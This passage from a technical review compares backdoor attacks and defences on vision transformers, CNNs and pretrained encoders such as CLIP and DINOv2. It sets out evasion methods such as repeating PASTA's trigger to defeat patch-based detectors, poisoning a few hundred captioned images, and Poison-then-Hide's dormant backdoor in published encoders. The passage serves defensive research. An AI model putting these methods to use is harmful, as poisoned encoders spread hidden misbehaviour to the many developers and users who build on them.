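| ViT-B, 1% | 97.02 | 1.26 | 81.90 | 81.82 |

This is good evidence that an idea from work on CNNs can protect a transformer, even on ImageNet, once someone rebuilds the convolutional part. But BadNets is easy to trap, and even a shortcut of one transformer block cut its ASR on ViT-B to 2.69%. On the small CNN, the defence against WaNet depended far more on the shortcut's size. WaNet's ASR after the defence was 1.33% with two convolutional blocks in the shortcut, 81.71% with one and 80.41% with three. A shortcut of six transformer blocks therefore may not stop WaNet on a ViT.

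The defence also kept the attack success rate at or below 1.90% against three adaptive attacks, but all three were tested on CNNs. The attacker knew the defence and the architecture and designed the poisoned images accordingly, but could not interfere with the training.

Fine-tuning pretrained models made defence easier. In a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, the vectors of BadNets images were separate from those of clean images, whereas in a randomly initialised ResNet-18 they were mixed. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained VGG-16, and their defence cut the ASR of a white-square trigger from 100% to 0.01%. The low figures on the ViTs may therefore be due as much to pretraining as to anything specific to transformers.

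### Comparing whole models

A defence can work without examining the network's internals. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer-protection authority that orders a model from a company and checks whether the company has planted a backdoor. The backdoors are semantic, meaning that the trigger is a kind of subject rather than a pattern added to the image. To plant one in a CIFAR-10 model, the researchers added images from an unrelated group of CIFAR-100 classes to the training data and labelled them all as one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

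The authority knows the clean training data and the training recipe. It trains 14 clean reference models and 14 backdoored ones, each from a different random starting point. To compare two models, it runs both on the same images, measures how much their class scores differ in direction on each image, and takes the standard deviation of these differences as the distance. A suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models. If the clean models score around 0.10 and the backdoored ones around 0.16, for instance, the authority might set its threshold at 0.13.

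Berta and colleagues measured success with Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored models that the method correctly identifies plus the share of clean models that it correctly identifies, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 1. With 14 backdoored and 14 clean models, each mistake lowers J by 1/14, or about 0.07. The table shows J for three architectures on CIFAR-10, broken down by the images used for the comparison.

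| Images | WideResNet | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Adversarially altered test images | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Training images | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Images reconstructed from the suspect model | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Random noise | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The method classified all 28 ViTs correctly with three of the five sets of images, and did at least as well on the ViTs as on either CNN. With only 28 models tested, the true error rate could still be modest rather than zero. The ViTs were also small, with a clean accuracy of 82%, and training 28 reference models the size of ViT-B on ImageNet would take far more compute. Most people who download a model also do not know its training data and recipe.

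Existing detectors did badly on the same kind of backdoor even in CNNs. K-Arm, which researchers developed for CNNs, searches for small triggers much as Neural Cleanse does. It had a J of 0.36 on ordinary ResNet-18 models and close to 0 on adversarially trained ones, because there was no small trigger to find.

### Architecture or settings?

Changing the dataset can weaken a defence as much as changing the architecture. Zhu and colleagues found that, with 10% of the images poisoned, fine-pruning cut the ASR of BadNets on ResNet-18 to 1.92% on CIFAR-10 but only to 56.75% on CIFAR-100. This 55-point difference on one architecture is larger than the 44-point difference between DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 under Trap and Replace. Chance also affects the results. When Abad and colleagues repeated one ResNet-18 experiment ten times, the ASR varied considerably for more than half of the defences.

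A defence's settings also affect its results. Wu and colleagues included ViT-B/16 in their benchmark, but they discuss defences only on PreAct-ResNet18, a CNN. There, the pruning threshold strongly affected both the ASR and the clean accuracy for ANP, EP and a third method, CLP. NAD worked only within a narrow range of settings, because too much weight on imitating the copy ruined accuracy and no weight let the Blended backdoor survive. ABL and I-BAU were much less sensitive to their settings.

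Abad and colleagues used every defence with its default settings, which they consider the only fair choice, but they acknowledge that this probably understates what several defences can do. The default settings are likely to hurt the ViT most, because they come from work on CNNs. On MNIST, the three CNNs kept a high clean accuracy under the defences, but the ViT lost a lot of accuracy under many of them. Scale cannot be the reason, because MNIST is so easy, but an unsuitable learning rate could be. Bai and colleagues found that training recipes for CNNs can work badly for transformers.

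The architecture is clearly the obstacle only for defences that need convolutional channels or batch normalisation. Other defences did worse on the ViT than on the convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-100, but nobody has separated the effect of self-attention from the effects of pretraining and unsuitable settings. The failures on ImageNet are mostly due to scale, since they affected all four networks.

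An owner can tune a defence more easily for accuracy than for security. If the defence ruins a ViT's clean accuracy, the owner can see that, change the learning rate and try again. But the owner can't measure the ASR without the trigger, which they don't have. A defence that preserves accuracy but leaves half of the triggered images misclassified, as Trap and Replace did on ViT-B/16, would therefore look like a success to them.

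## Can a transformer's patches and attention be used to defend it?

A transformer's attention weights give some indication of which parts of an image influenced its output, and a defender can remove or rearrange the image's patches. Subramanya and colleagues used attention to find and cover triggers, which cut the attack success rate of the Hidden Trigger attack on ViT-Base from 61.4% to 16.4%. Doan and colleagues removed and shuffled patches and detected at least 90% of BadNets images on a ViT. However, PASTA evades both defences if the attacker pastes ten copies of its trigger into the image. Karayalçin and colleagues' defence uses only a ViT's weights and finds some triggers that the other two miss.

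None of these methods makes self-attention itself more resistant to backdoors. They work only if the vulnerable network behaves in a recognisable way when the trigger is present, and an attacker can try to change that behaviour.

### Covering the most influential region

Subramanya and colleagues apply their defence to each image when the model classifies it. After the model gives an answer, the defender computes an attribution map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributed to that answer. For transformers, the researchers used GradRollOut, which combines attention weights across layers using gradients. The defender then covers the region with the highest values, runs the model again and uses the second answer.

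The defender finds the region by adding up the map's values within a sliding window instead of taking the single highest point. Suppose a trigger lies across four patches with values of 3, 3, 2 and 2, and a cat's ear lies across four with values of 4, 1, 1 and 1. The ear has the highest single value, but the trigger has the higher total, 10 against 7, so the defender covers the trigger.

The main test used the Hidden Trigger attack with a 30-by-30-pixel trigger. The trigger never appears in the training images, which should make it harder to locate. The table gives the results in percent.

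| Network | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| ResNet18 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 55.4 |
| ResNet50 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| PatchConv | 38.4 | 14.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| ViT-Base | 61.4 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 76.9 |
| CaiT | 81.6 | 31.0 | 81.7 | 74.2 |

For the three CNNs, covering the highlighted region lowered accuracy by 10 to 13 points but hardly affected the attack. The maps evidently highlighted the object and missed the trigger. In an earlier version of the work, Subramanya and colleagues also measured the overlap between the highlighted region and the trigger, and found it was greater for transformers than for CNNs.

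The comparison is not entirely fair to the CNNs, because their maps came from a different method, Grad-CAM, which normally uses the last convolutional layer. In ResNet50 that layer has a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, compared with 14 by 14 patches in ViT-Base. Subramanya and colleagues also note that others had already located BadNets triggers in CNNs, so a defender can sometimes find a trigger without attention. Still, the defence worked well on PatchConv, which is mostly convolutional and has attention only at the end, so a single attention block may be enough to reveal the trigger.

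Without a defence, ResMLP was the most robust network, with a Hidden Trigger ASR of 23.2% and a clean accuracy of 75.8%. ViT-Base with the defence did slightly better on both measures. ResMLP cannot use the same defence because it has no attention weights, and the researchers knew of no reliable attribution method for such networks. They also tried STRIP, but it could not separate clean from triggered images on ResMLP and the ResNets because the images' entropies were too similar.

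The defender has to guess the trigger's size. When the researchers varied the cover from 10 by 10 to 70 by 70 pixels, the attack success rate was lowest at 30 by 30, the trigger's actual size, but every size gave a lower rate than no defence. Accuracy on clean images of the source class changed little.

### Dropping tokens during training

Covering part of a clean image can hide something the model needs. Subramanya and colleagues therefore trained ViT-Base to cope with missing regions. For each training image, they found the region most responsible for the correct label and either painted it black or dropped its tokens. A transformer can process a shorter sequence, so dropping tokens avoids training it on images with unnatural black squares.

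The table gives the results for the Hidden Trigger attack in percent. Accuracy here refers only to clean images of the source class.

| Training | ASR before covering | ASR after covering | Accuracy before covering | Accuracy after covering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.4 | 16.4 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| Black squares | 59.0 | 12.6 | 79.8 | 76.4 |
| Dropped tokens | 42.0 | 8.0 | 88.3 | 82.7 |

Dropping tokens during training lowered the attack success rate by 19 points, even before the defender covered any part of the image. The researchers think this makes the model use larger areas of the image, so a small trigger has less influence.

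The gain may be smaller than it looks. With ten pairs of classes and 50 validation images per class, every percentage should be a multiple of 0.2, but the exact accuracies for dropped tokens are 88.33% and 82.67%, which would fit six pairs. If this row covers fewer pairs, part of the improvement may come from easier classes.

### Triggers that covering misses

WaNet bends the whole image, so covering one region leaves most of the warp in place. A square of 30 by 30 pixels hides less than 2% of a 224 by 224 image. Covering the most influential region lowered WaNet's ASR on ViT-Base from 41.8% to 36.0%, and covering a random region lowered it to 39.6%. If the test used 500 images, as the other tests apparently did, using attention to choose the region prevented only 18 more misclassifications than choosing it at random.

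Liu and colleagues tested the defence against PASTA, whose faint trigger works in almost any patch and barely changes the attention map. The table gives the ASR, in percent, on ViT-Base after covering. Without the defence, every attack in the table had an ASR above 92%.

| Attack | Ten ImageNet classes | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.8 | 3.0 | 33.6 | 1.6 |
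| WaNet | 78.4 | 88.8 | 14.5 | 1.6 |
| BadViT | 52.0 | 98.4 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| DBIA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PASTA, one trigger | 57.4 | 96.5 | 61.5 | 55.6 |
| PASTA, ten copies | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The defence works well against BadNets, the simplest attack. Against PASTA it helps only if the attacker uses a single copy of the trigger, because covering one of ten copies leaves the other nine. The defender could cover ten regions, but ten 30-by-30-pixel squares would hide up to 18% of the image, and the attacker could then use twenty copies.

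Some of the other figures are puzzling. BadViT's trigger is designed to attract attention and fits into one patch, so it should be the easiest to find, yet it survived almost untouched on three datasets. WaNet nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100, although a small square cannot hide a warp. (DBIA is less surprising, because its trigger measures 48 by 48 pixels and a smaller cover would leave part of it visible.)

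Clean accuracy also fell much further than in the original tests. The PASTA model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 97.6% to 73.9%, whereas Subramanya and colleagues' ViT-Base lost two points on ImageNet. The exact figures deserve little weight because the two groups may have implemented the defence differently. The finding that the defence fails against ten copies is more reliable, because it covers only one region.

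### Removing and shuffling patches

Doan and colleagues look for changes in the model's prediction instead of locating the trigger. They divide the image into a grid of squares, for example 8 by 8, which need not match the patches the model uses. PatchDrop removes random squares, and PatchShuffle shuffles them all. The defender repeats both operations many times and counts how often the predicted label changes.

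Dropping exposes local triggers because they occupy so little of the image. A ViT can usually still recognise a cat with a few squares missing. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, clean accuracy fell only slightly even when almost half of the image was gone. But a white square in one grid cell disappears as soon as PatchDrop removes that cell, and the label then changes from "truck" back to "cat". If each trial removes 6 of 64 cells, the chance of losing the trigger is 6/64, or about 9%. Over 20 trials, the chance of losing it at least once is

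1 − (58/64)²⁰ ≈ 86%

A distributed trigger survives this test because the other 58 cells still contain parts of it. Shuffling the cells exposes it. The cat's head, legs and tail end up in the wrong places, but each cell keeps its piece of the trigger, so the predicted label often changes for a clean picture and stays the same for a triggered one. Doan and colleagues saw this with ReFool's reflections, which the ViT evidently recognised from their pieces in any order.

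The decision rule combines the two tests. Let F_d(x) be the number of trials in which dropping changes the label of image x, and F_s(x) the number in which shuffling does. The defender calculates both for fewer than 1,000 clean images. The 90th percentile of F_d becomes the threshold k_d, and the 10th percentile of F_s becomes k_s. The rule flags a new image if

F_d(x) > k_d or F_s(x) < k_s

Suppose there are 20 trials of each kind, k_d is 1 and k_s is 12.

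| Image | Label changes after dropping | Label changes after shuffling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0 | 17 | Accepted |
| Cat with a white square | 3 | 14 | Flagged, because 3 > 1 |
| Cat with a faint reflection | 0 | 2 | Flagged, because 2 < 12 |
| Clean close-up of fur | 0 | 5 | Flagged by mistake |

The last image is a false alarm. Fur looks much the same in any order, so shuffling hardly affects the model's answer.

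The next table shows the percentage of triggered images that the rule detected, followed by the percentage of clean images that it flagged by mistake.

| Trigger and dataset | ViT | DeiT | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 90.1 / 0.5 | 91.9 / 3.8 | 88.8 / 10.7 | 90.0 / 12.3 |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 94.9 / 1.2 | 93.6 / 2.3 | 93.8 / 10.0 | 93.9 / 7.1 |
| BadNets, TinyImageNet | 95.8 / 35.3 | 95.8 / 35.3 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.6 / 57.4 |
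| ReFool, CIFAR-10 | 90.0 / 16.8 | 66.8 / 18.5 | 48.9 / 10.7 | 79.1 / 33.1 |
| ReFool, GTSRB | 84.1 / 4.4 | 83.6 / 6.4 | 80.2 / 3.4 | 83.3 / 7.9 |
| ReFool, TinyImageNet | 90.9 / 12.3 | 85.3 / 15.0 | 12.0 / 4.0 | 5.1 / 1.1 |

With BadNets, the rule detected about as many triggered images on these two CNNs as on the transformers, but with more false alarms. With ReFool, the transformers had a large advantage on TinyImageNet and almost none on traffic signs.

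According to the paper's text, the false-alarm rate for BadNets on transformers was below 3%, but on TinyImageNet it was about 35%. That is also more than the thresholds should allow, since each should flag at most about a tenth of clean images, and together at most about a fifth. Either the clean images used to set the thresholds were unrepresentative, or the researchers set the thresholds differently for this dataset.

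When few images carry a trigger, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. Among 10,000 traffic signs, ten of which carry the BadNets trigger, the rule would catch nine or ten on the ViT and wrongly flag about 120 clean ones. At the TinyImageNet false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,500.

False alarms matter less to an owner who only wants to clean a training set. Doan and colleagues trained models for 50 passes over poisoned data, used the rule to discard suspicious images and retrained. They assumed the owner had no clean images for setting thresholds, so they used the strictest thresholds. The ViT's ASR with a local trigger fell to 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on the other two datasets, which is about chance level. The ViT's accuracy stayed within one point of the original. ResNet18 lost about four points on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and BiT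 lost almost nine on TinyImageNet, because the rule discarded more of their clean images.

This kind of defence may not need self-attention. Lee and colleagues found that processing patches also disrupts ordinary triggers in Vim, which has no self-attention.

### Attacks that survive patch processing

When Liu and colleagues tested the same detector on ViT-Base, it failed even against BadNets. Across four datasets, it flagged between 0% and 3.4% of BadNets images but about 10% of clean ones. Averaged over all the attacks they tried, it flagged 10.34% of triggered images and 9.79% of clean ones, which is about as good as flagging a tenth of all images at random.

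Differences in how much the images were disrupted could explain the conflict with Doan and colleagues' results. In a separate test on ten ImageNet classes, Liu and colleagues found that dropping patches reduced the BadNets model's clean accuracy from 89.0% to 71.4% and its ASR from 99.8% to 58.2%. Suppose a triggered image's label changes in 42 of 100 trials, while the labels of the least stable tenth of clean images change in at least 60. The threshold k_d is then about 60, so the triggered image passes as clean. Dropping fewer patches would change fewer clean labels and lower the threshold. Doan and colleagues got consistently good results by removing about 10% of the grid.

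PASTA was easier to detect than BadNets when it used a single trigger. With that trigger at a fixed position, the detector flagged 73.4% of PASTA's images on CIFAR-10 and 31.4% on the ten ImageNet classes, but none on CIFAR-100. With ten copies of the trigger, the rates fell to 4.0% on CIFAR-10 and 1.8% on the ImageNet classes. If PatchDrop removes half of the patches, a single copy disappears half of the time, but all ten disappear in only about one trial in a thousand.

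Liu and colleagues also measured how well the attacks worked on the altered images. Averaged over dropping, shuffling and both together, PASTA's ASR on the ten ImageNet classes was 38.4% with one copy of the trigger and 91.0% with ten. WaNet, without repeated copies, still had an ASR of 92.2% after dropping and 83.2% after shuffling.

*An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks and Vision Transformers* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results with another faint trigger. The attacker controls the training, places the trigger where the model's attention is already highest, and adjusts the trigger and the model together. The table gives the results of patch processing in percent. ImageNette is another set of ten ImageNet classes.

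| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, low resolution | 98.8 | 73.5 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Flowers, high resolution | 84.5 | 72.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 | 83.5 | 89.7 | 79.0 |
| GTSRB | 99.3 | 90.7 | 95.3 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.3 | 89.7 | 75.0 | 71.3 |
| ImageNette | 90.3 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 86.2 |

Dropping and shuffling patches still left between 72% and 91% of triggered images classified as the target class. Gong and colleagues suggest that a defender can do this to only a limited number of patches without ruining the model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the defence did lower accuracy by almost 11 points, and the attack success rate was still 83.5%.

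The special trigger may not be the reason, though. Subramanya and colleagues' version of the Hidden Trigger attack survived patch processing about as well in the same tests, with an ASR of 70.5% to 90.1%. On CIFAR-100, its ASR was higher with the defence than in an earlier table without it (90.1% against 78.8%). Patch processing is unlikely to strengthen an attack, so the two figures probably come from different training runs or settings. Small differences between attacks therefore mean little here. TrojViT's ASR, by contrast, fell to between 34% and 59%.

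Gong and colleagues measured the remaining attack success rate, not the share of triggered images flagged, so their figures don't directly contradict Doan and colleagues' detection rates. Their attack wasn't built specifically to defeat patch processing, so an attacker who targeted the decision rule directly might do better still.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Karayalçin and colleagues had to know the trigger to find and remove a model's backdoor direction, but they also propose a check that needs neither the trigger nor any images. The early layers of a clean ViT mostly process simple features, so they are unlikely to push the model straight towards a class such as "truck". A backdoor creates a shortcut from the trigger to the target class, which may leave unusually large weights in the early layers.

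The last layer of the model has a vector c_i for each class i, and moving the class token along c_i raises the model's score for that class. In each earlier layer, a matrix W writes to the residual stream. Each entry of c_iᵀW measures how strongly one input to that matrix pushes towards class i, or away if the entry is negative. The defender takes the absolute values of these entries in the first n layers and adds up those larger than a threshold t to get a total, s_i, for each class.

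The check then compares the highest score with the rest:

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(σ, t)

Here σ is the standard deviation of all the scores except the highest. If Z exceeds 3, the defender treats the model as backdoored and the highest-scoring class as the attacker's target. Using t as a minimum avoids dividing by zero when only one class has any large entries.

Suppose the vector for "truck" is (0.6, 0.8) and t is 0.5. A column of W equal to (1, 2) gives 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, which counts towards the score, but a column equal to (1, −0.5) gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which does not. If "truck" has a total of 4 and the other four classes have 2, 1, 2 and 1, then σ is 0.5 and Z is (4 − 2) / 0.5 = 4, so the check flags the model. If the total for "truck" were 3, Z would be 2 and the model would pass.

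On the ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench, the check easily detected WaNet and BppAttack. WaNet's target class stood out at many combinations of n and t. SSBA was often borderline, and TrojanNN, which uses a local trigger, left no clear sign. The results were roughly the same across three datasets and several poisoning rates.

These results partly match the order in which triggers reach the class token, since those of WaNet and BppAttack reach it early and TrojanNN's reaches it late. But SSBA's trigger also reaches it early and is harder to detect, so timing alone cannot explain the results.

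The check takes about a minute per model and works best on the triggers that covering parts of an image is least effective against. A user could therefore run it once on a downloaded ViT and also cover suspicious regions in individual images. Karayalçin and colleagues say the two older defences work well only against local triggers, although Doan and colleagues detected 84% to 91% of ReFool images on a ViT.

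The main practical difficulty is choosing n and t. Karayalçin and colleagues report results for many combinations but give no false-alarm rate for clean models. A user with a single suspicious model has no known backdoors to tune the settings on, and trying many settings until one gives a score above 3 could make a clean model look backdoored.

They acknowledge that an attacker who fully controls training could bypass the check fairly easily, but they did not measure this. Such an attacker could keep the early weights from standing out while the model learns the trigger. Someone who only contributes images cannot do this directly. However, the WaNet attacker in these models also controlled training, so the tests do not show whether a WaNet backdoor planted through data alone would be as easy to detect.

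### The cost of a faint trigger

PASTA's faint trigger helps it evade human inspection and attention maps, but also makes it sensitive to blurring. Liu and colleagues smoothed images with a 5-by-5-pixel filter, which mixes each pixel with its neighbours. With one trigger, the ASR fell from 100% to 22.8% on CIFAR-10 and to 1.0% on the ten ImageNet classes. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points. Ten copies of the trigger raised the ASR to 71.8% on CIFAR-10 but only to 3.9% on the ImageNet classes.

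Smoothing can be used with any architecture, and in this test it did better against ten copies of PASTA's trigger than either defence designed for transformers. It would probably do little against an ordinary white square, because a 5 by 5 filter leaves the central 12 by 12 pixels of a 16 by 16 square completely white.

A trigger made stronger to survive smoothing may be easier to detect in other ways. Neural Cleanse flags a model when its anomaly index exceeds 2. In Liu and colleagues' tests on a small ViT, the index was 7.05 for BadNets and 6.13 for BadViT, but below 2 for PASTA. Using both Neural Cleanse and smoothing would make it harder for the attacker to choose a trigger, but Liu and colleagues tested each defence separately.

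## Are large pretrained encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 vulnerable?

Attackers can backdoor large pretrained encoders, sometimes with very little poisoned data. In one experiment, poisoning about 230 of 2.3 million images produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on a CLIP model. That model's image encoder was a ResNet-50, but attacks have also worked on CLIP models with ViT encoders and on DINOv2, a ViT trained on images without labels or captions.

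An encoder turns an image into a vector that other models use. Training a good one takes hundreds of millions of images, so most developers download one and build on it. A backdoor in a single encoder can therefore spread to many classifiers, chatbots and robots, even if their developers used no poisoned images themselves.

### How the encoders learn

Encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP learn without class labels. Some methods train the network to produce similar vectors for two altered versions of the same picture, such as two crops, and different vectors for different pictures. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on pictures and captions from the web, so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors.

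In a batch of pictures and captions, let s_ij be the similarity between picture i and caption j. The model's probability of matching picture i with its own caption is

p_i = exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ)

where τ is a learned constant that sharpens the differences. Training raises this probability, along with the probability of matching each caption with its own picture. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with two others, and τ is 0.1. Then p_i is e³ / (e³ + 2e), or about 79%.

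Developers mainly use the finished encoder either to train a new classifier on its vectors or to classify images "zero-shot", with no further training. For zero-shot classification, the text encoder turns phrases such as "a photo of a truck" into vectors, and the model picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's. If an attacker pairs cat pictures containing the white square with captions about trucks, training moves the vectors of such pictures towards those of phrases about trucks.

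### A few hundred pictures among millions

Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis first tested this attack in 2021, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of 3 million captioned web images, and poisoned 300 of them, or 0.01%. The ASR in zero-shot classification was about 50%. Two unrelated pictures normally had a similarity of about 0.1, but adding the trigger to both raised it to 0.78.

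The attack has to change the image encoder, but training could also lower the loss by moving the captions' vectors. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions containing the target word, because moving the vectors for one kind of picture is easier than moving the vectors for all those captions.

The number of poisoned images mattered more than their share of the data. With 300 poisoned images, the attack worked about equally well whether the training set had 50,000 images or 3 million. Collecting more clean data may therefore offer little protection. However, the backdoor sometimes affected zero-shot classification but not a new last layer trained on the same encoder.

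All these models used ResNet image encoders, so the experiments show that image-text training is open to poisoning but say nothing about ViTs.

### ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on the same data

In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models with both kinds of image encoder. They could download only 2.3 million of the CC3M image-text pairs because many links had expired. The target class was "banana", and they measured the zero-shot attack success rate (ASR) on ImageNet.

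| Trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR, ResNet-50 | ASR, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.01% (ResNet-50), 0.1% (ViT) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Square, captions left correct | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| Blended | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| SIG | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% |

The 100% success rate at 0.01% poisoning applies only to ResNet-50. The ViT's poisoning rate was ten times higher for the same trigger. The researchers looked for low rates that still worked, so the ViT may have needed more poison. The ResNet-50 success rate is also twice the 50% that Carlini and Terzis measured. The later attack probably did better partly because it wrote captions from templates like the phrases used in zero-shot classification, whereas their 2021 backdoor attack used only captions already in the dataset.

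Neither encoder was safer against every trigger. The ViT resisted WaNet and the correctly captioned images much better, but it was more vulnerable to Blended and SIG. The Blended result is the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues saw with a faint blended cartoon on ordinary classifiers.

These models were also weak, with zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet of about 15 to 17%. WaNet has repeatedly done badly on undertrained transformers, so its 12.2% here may not apply to a CLIP model trained on hundreds of millions of image-text pairs.

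### Finding the poisoned pictures

Poisoning so few images has a drawback for the attacker, because the trigger gives those images unusual vectors and a small random sample contains hardly any others like them. If 0.01% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 1,024 images contains about 0.1 poisoned images on average. If one appears, its nearest neighbours are almost certainly clean images some distance away.

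Huang, Erfani and colleagues used this to detect poisoned images. One of their scores, the simplified local outlier factor, compares an image's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour with the same distance for each of its k nearest neighbours:

SLOF(q) = average over the neighbours o of [d_k(q) / d_k(o)]

If a poisoned image is 0.6 from its 16th-nearest neighbour, and each of its neighbours is 0.3 from its own 16th-nearest neighbour, the poisoned image scores 2. A clean image in an evenly filled region scores about 1.

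They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one. With ResNet-50, the AUC was at least 97% for every attack. With ViT-B/16, it ranged from 71% to 99% and was lowest for the correctly captioned images, which had mostly failed to create a backdoor anyway. A defender who plans to use a ViT can first train a ResNet-50, use it to clean the data, and then train the ViT on what is left.

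The researchers removed the most suspicious 10% of the images and retrained the ResNet-50 model. The ASR fell below 1% for most triggers, with little effect on clean accuracy. For the square trigger, removing 1% was enough. That still meant discarding 23,000 images to eliminate 230 poisoned ones, but many of the others were useless, such as placeholders reading "this image is no longer available".

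The same search turned up what looks like a backdoor that nobody planted. Near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, appear 798 times in CC3M, about 0.03% of the dataset. The researchers searched for a pattern that would make a model match other images with that caption, much as Neural Cleanse reconstructs triggers. In their own model, trained on CC3M, the pattern had an ASR of 92.4%. In a public model from the OpenCLIP project, trained on the larger CC12M dataset, the ASR was 98.9%.

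The public model has a ResNet-50 image encoder, so this result is not evidence about released ViTs. Such a search can also find patterns that fool a model for other reasons, as with the natural backdoors in ordinary ResNet-50 classifiers. The repeated cake pictures are a plausible cause, but a firmer test would be to remove them, retrain the model and search again.

### A backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

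Fine-tuning on clean data often weakens a backdoor, but *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which clean fine-tuning activates the backdoor. The attacker publishes an encoder that hardly responds to the trigger. When the victim fine-tunes all its weights on their own clean images, the resulting classifier has a working backdoor.

The attacker first guesses what the victim will use the encoder for and collects similar images. They fine-tune several copies of the encoder as stand-ins for the victim's future model and design a faint trigger that works on all of them. They then train the encoder to do the expected task well and to respond to the trigger. Finally, they train it to stop responding to the trigger while keeping it close to the original encoder.

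Teaching the encoder the expected task appears to be important. In ResNet-50 encoders saved at different points in the poisoning stage, higher accuracy on that task correlated with a higher ASR after the victim's fine-tuning (coefficient 0.54). Jin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor and the task then share features, so fine-tuning cannot easily erase one and keep the other. Accuracy alone is not enough, however, since an older attack, Hibernated Backdoor, reached 68% accuracy on the task before fine-tuning but an ASR of only 12.3% afterwards. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why clean fine-tuning brings the backdoor back.

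The tests used satellite photographs, with "parking lot" as the target class. In the first test, attacker and victim used different images from one dataset, RESISC. In the second, the victim used another dataset, UC Merced. The last column of the table gives a stricter ASR, which excludes images that belong to the target class and images the model already assigned to it without the trigger.

| Encoder | ASR before fine-tuning, RESISC | ASR after fine-tuning, RESISC | Stricter ASR after fine-tuning, UC Merced |
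|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 6.1% | 60.4% | 48.9% |
| DINOv2 | – | – | 39.7% |

On tissue slides from a hospital not included in the victim's data, the stricter ASR was 71.8% for ResNet-50, 48.9% for CLIP and 40.5% for DINOv2. The attack worked on all the encoders, but less well on the two pretrained transformers. CLIP's results varied a lot between runs (±17 points), so they don't show whether CLIP or DINOv2 is more vulnerable.

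Jin and colleagues conclude that CLIP is harder to backdoor than ResNet-50, probably because clean fine-tuning changes CLIP's representations more. Their accuracy figures fit this explanation poorly. After fine-tuning on RESISC, the backdoored ResNet-50's accuracy on its original task, ImageNet, fell from 75.6% to 29.0%, while CLIP's fell only from 85.6% to 85.2%. By that measure ResNet-50 changed more, although shifts in its batch normalisation could account for part of the drop.

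The comparison does not isolate the effect of self-attention either, because the CLIP encoder's greater resistance could come from its size or its training. It has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50, and it was trained first on captioned web images and then on labelled ones, including ImageNet.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker must predict the victim's task and target class, but doesn't need the victim's images or many of their own. In a test on house numbers with ResNet-18, the attack success rate was 55.3% even though the victim had about 200 times as much data as the attacker.

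The attack fails if the victim's images look too different from those the encoder was prepared for. The same kind of encoder, prepared for photographed house numbers, had a stricter ASR of 45.2% when the victim also used house numbers, but only 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, even though both datasets have the same ten classes.

The attack also fails if the victim happens to have clean, correctly labelled copies of the pictures that the attacker poisoned. The stricter ASR was zero when the victim had copies of all of them and averaged 6.4% with copies of three quarters. With a quarter or a half, the result varied widely from run to run. A victim with private data, such as a hospital, is unlikely to have these copies.

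A dormant backdoor can activate even when the victim updates only a few weights. In a single run on ResNet-18, the victim used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full network. The attack success rate reached 55.0%, although only 2.5% of the parameters were updated.

### Seven defences against the dormant backdoor

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences on the satellite-photograph models.

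| Defence | How it works | Encoder | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a trigger for each class | ResNet-50 | Flagged 1 of 10 backdoored models, but suspected the wrong classes |
| DECREE | Reconstructs a trigger without using classes | ResNet-50 | Flagged 0 of 10 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes inactive channels | ResNet-50 | ASR of 20.1%, then 47.6% after more fine-tuning |
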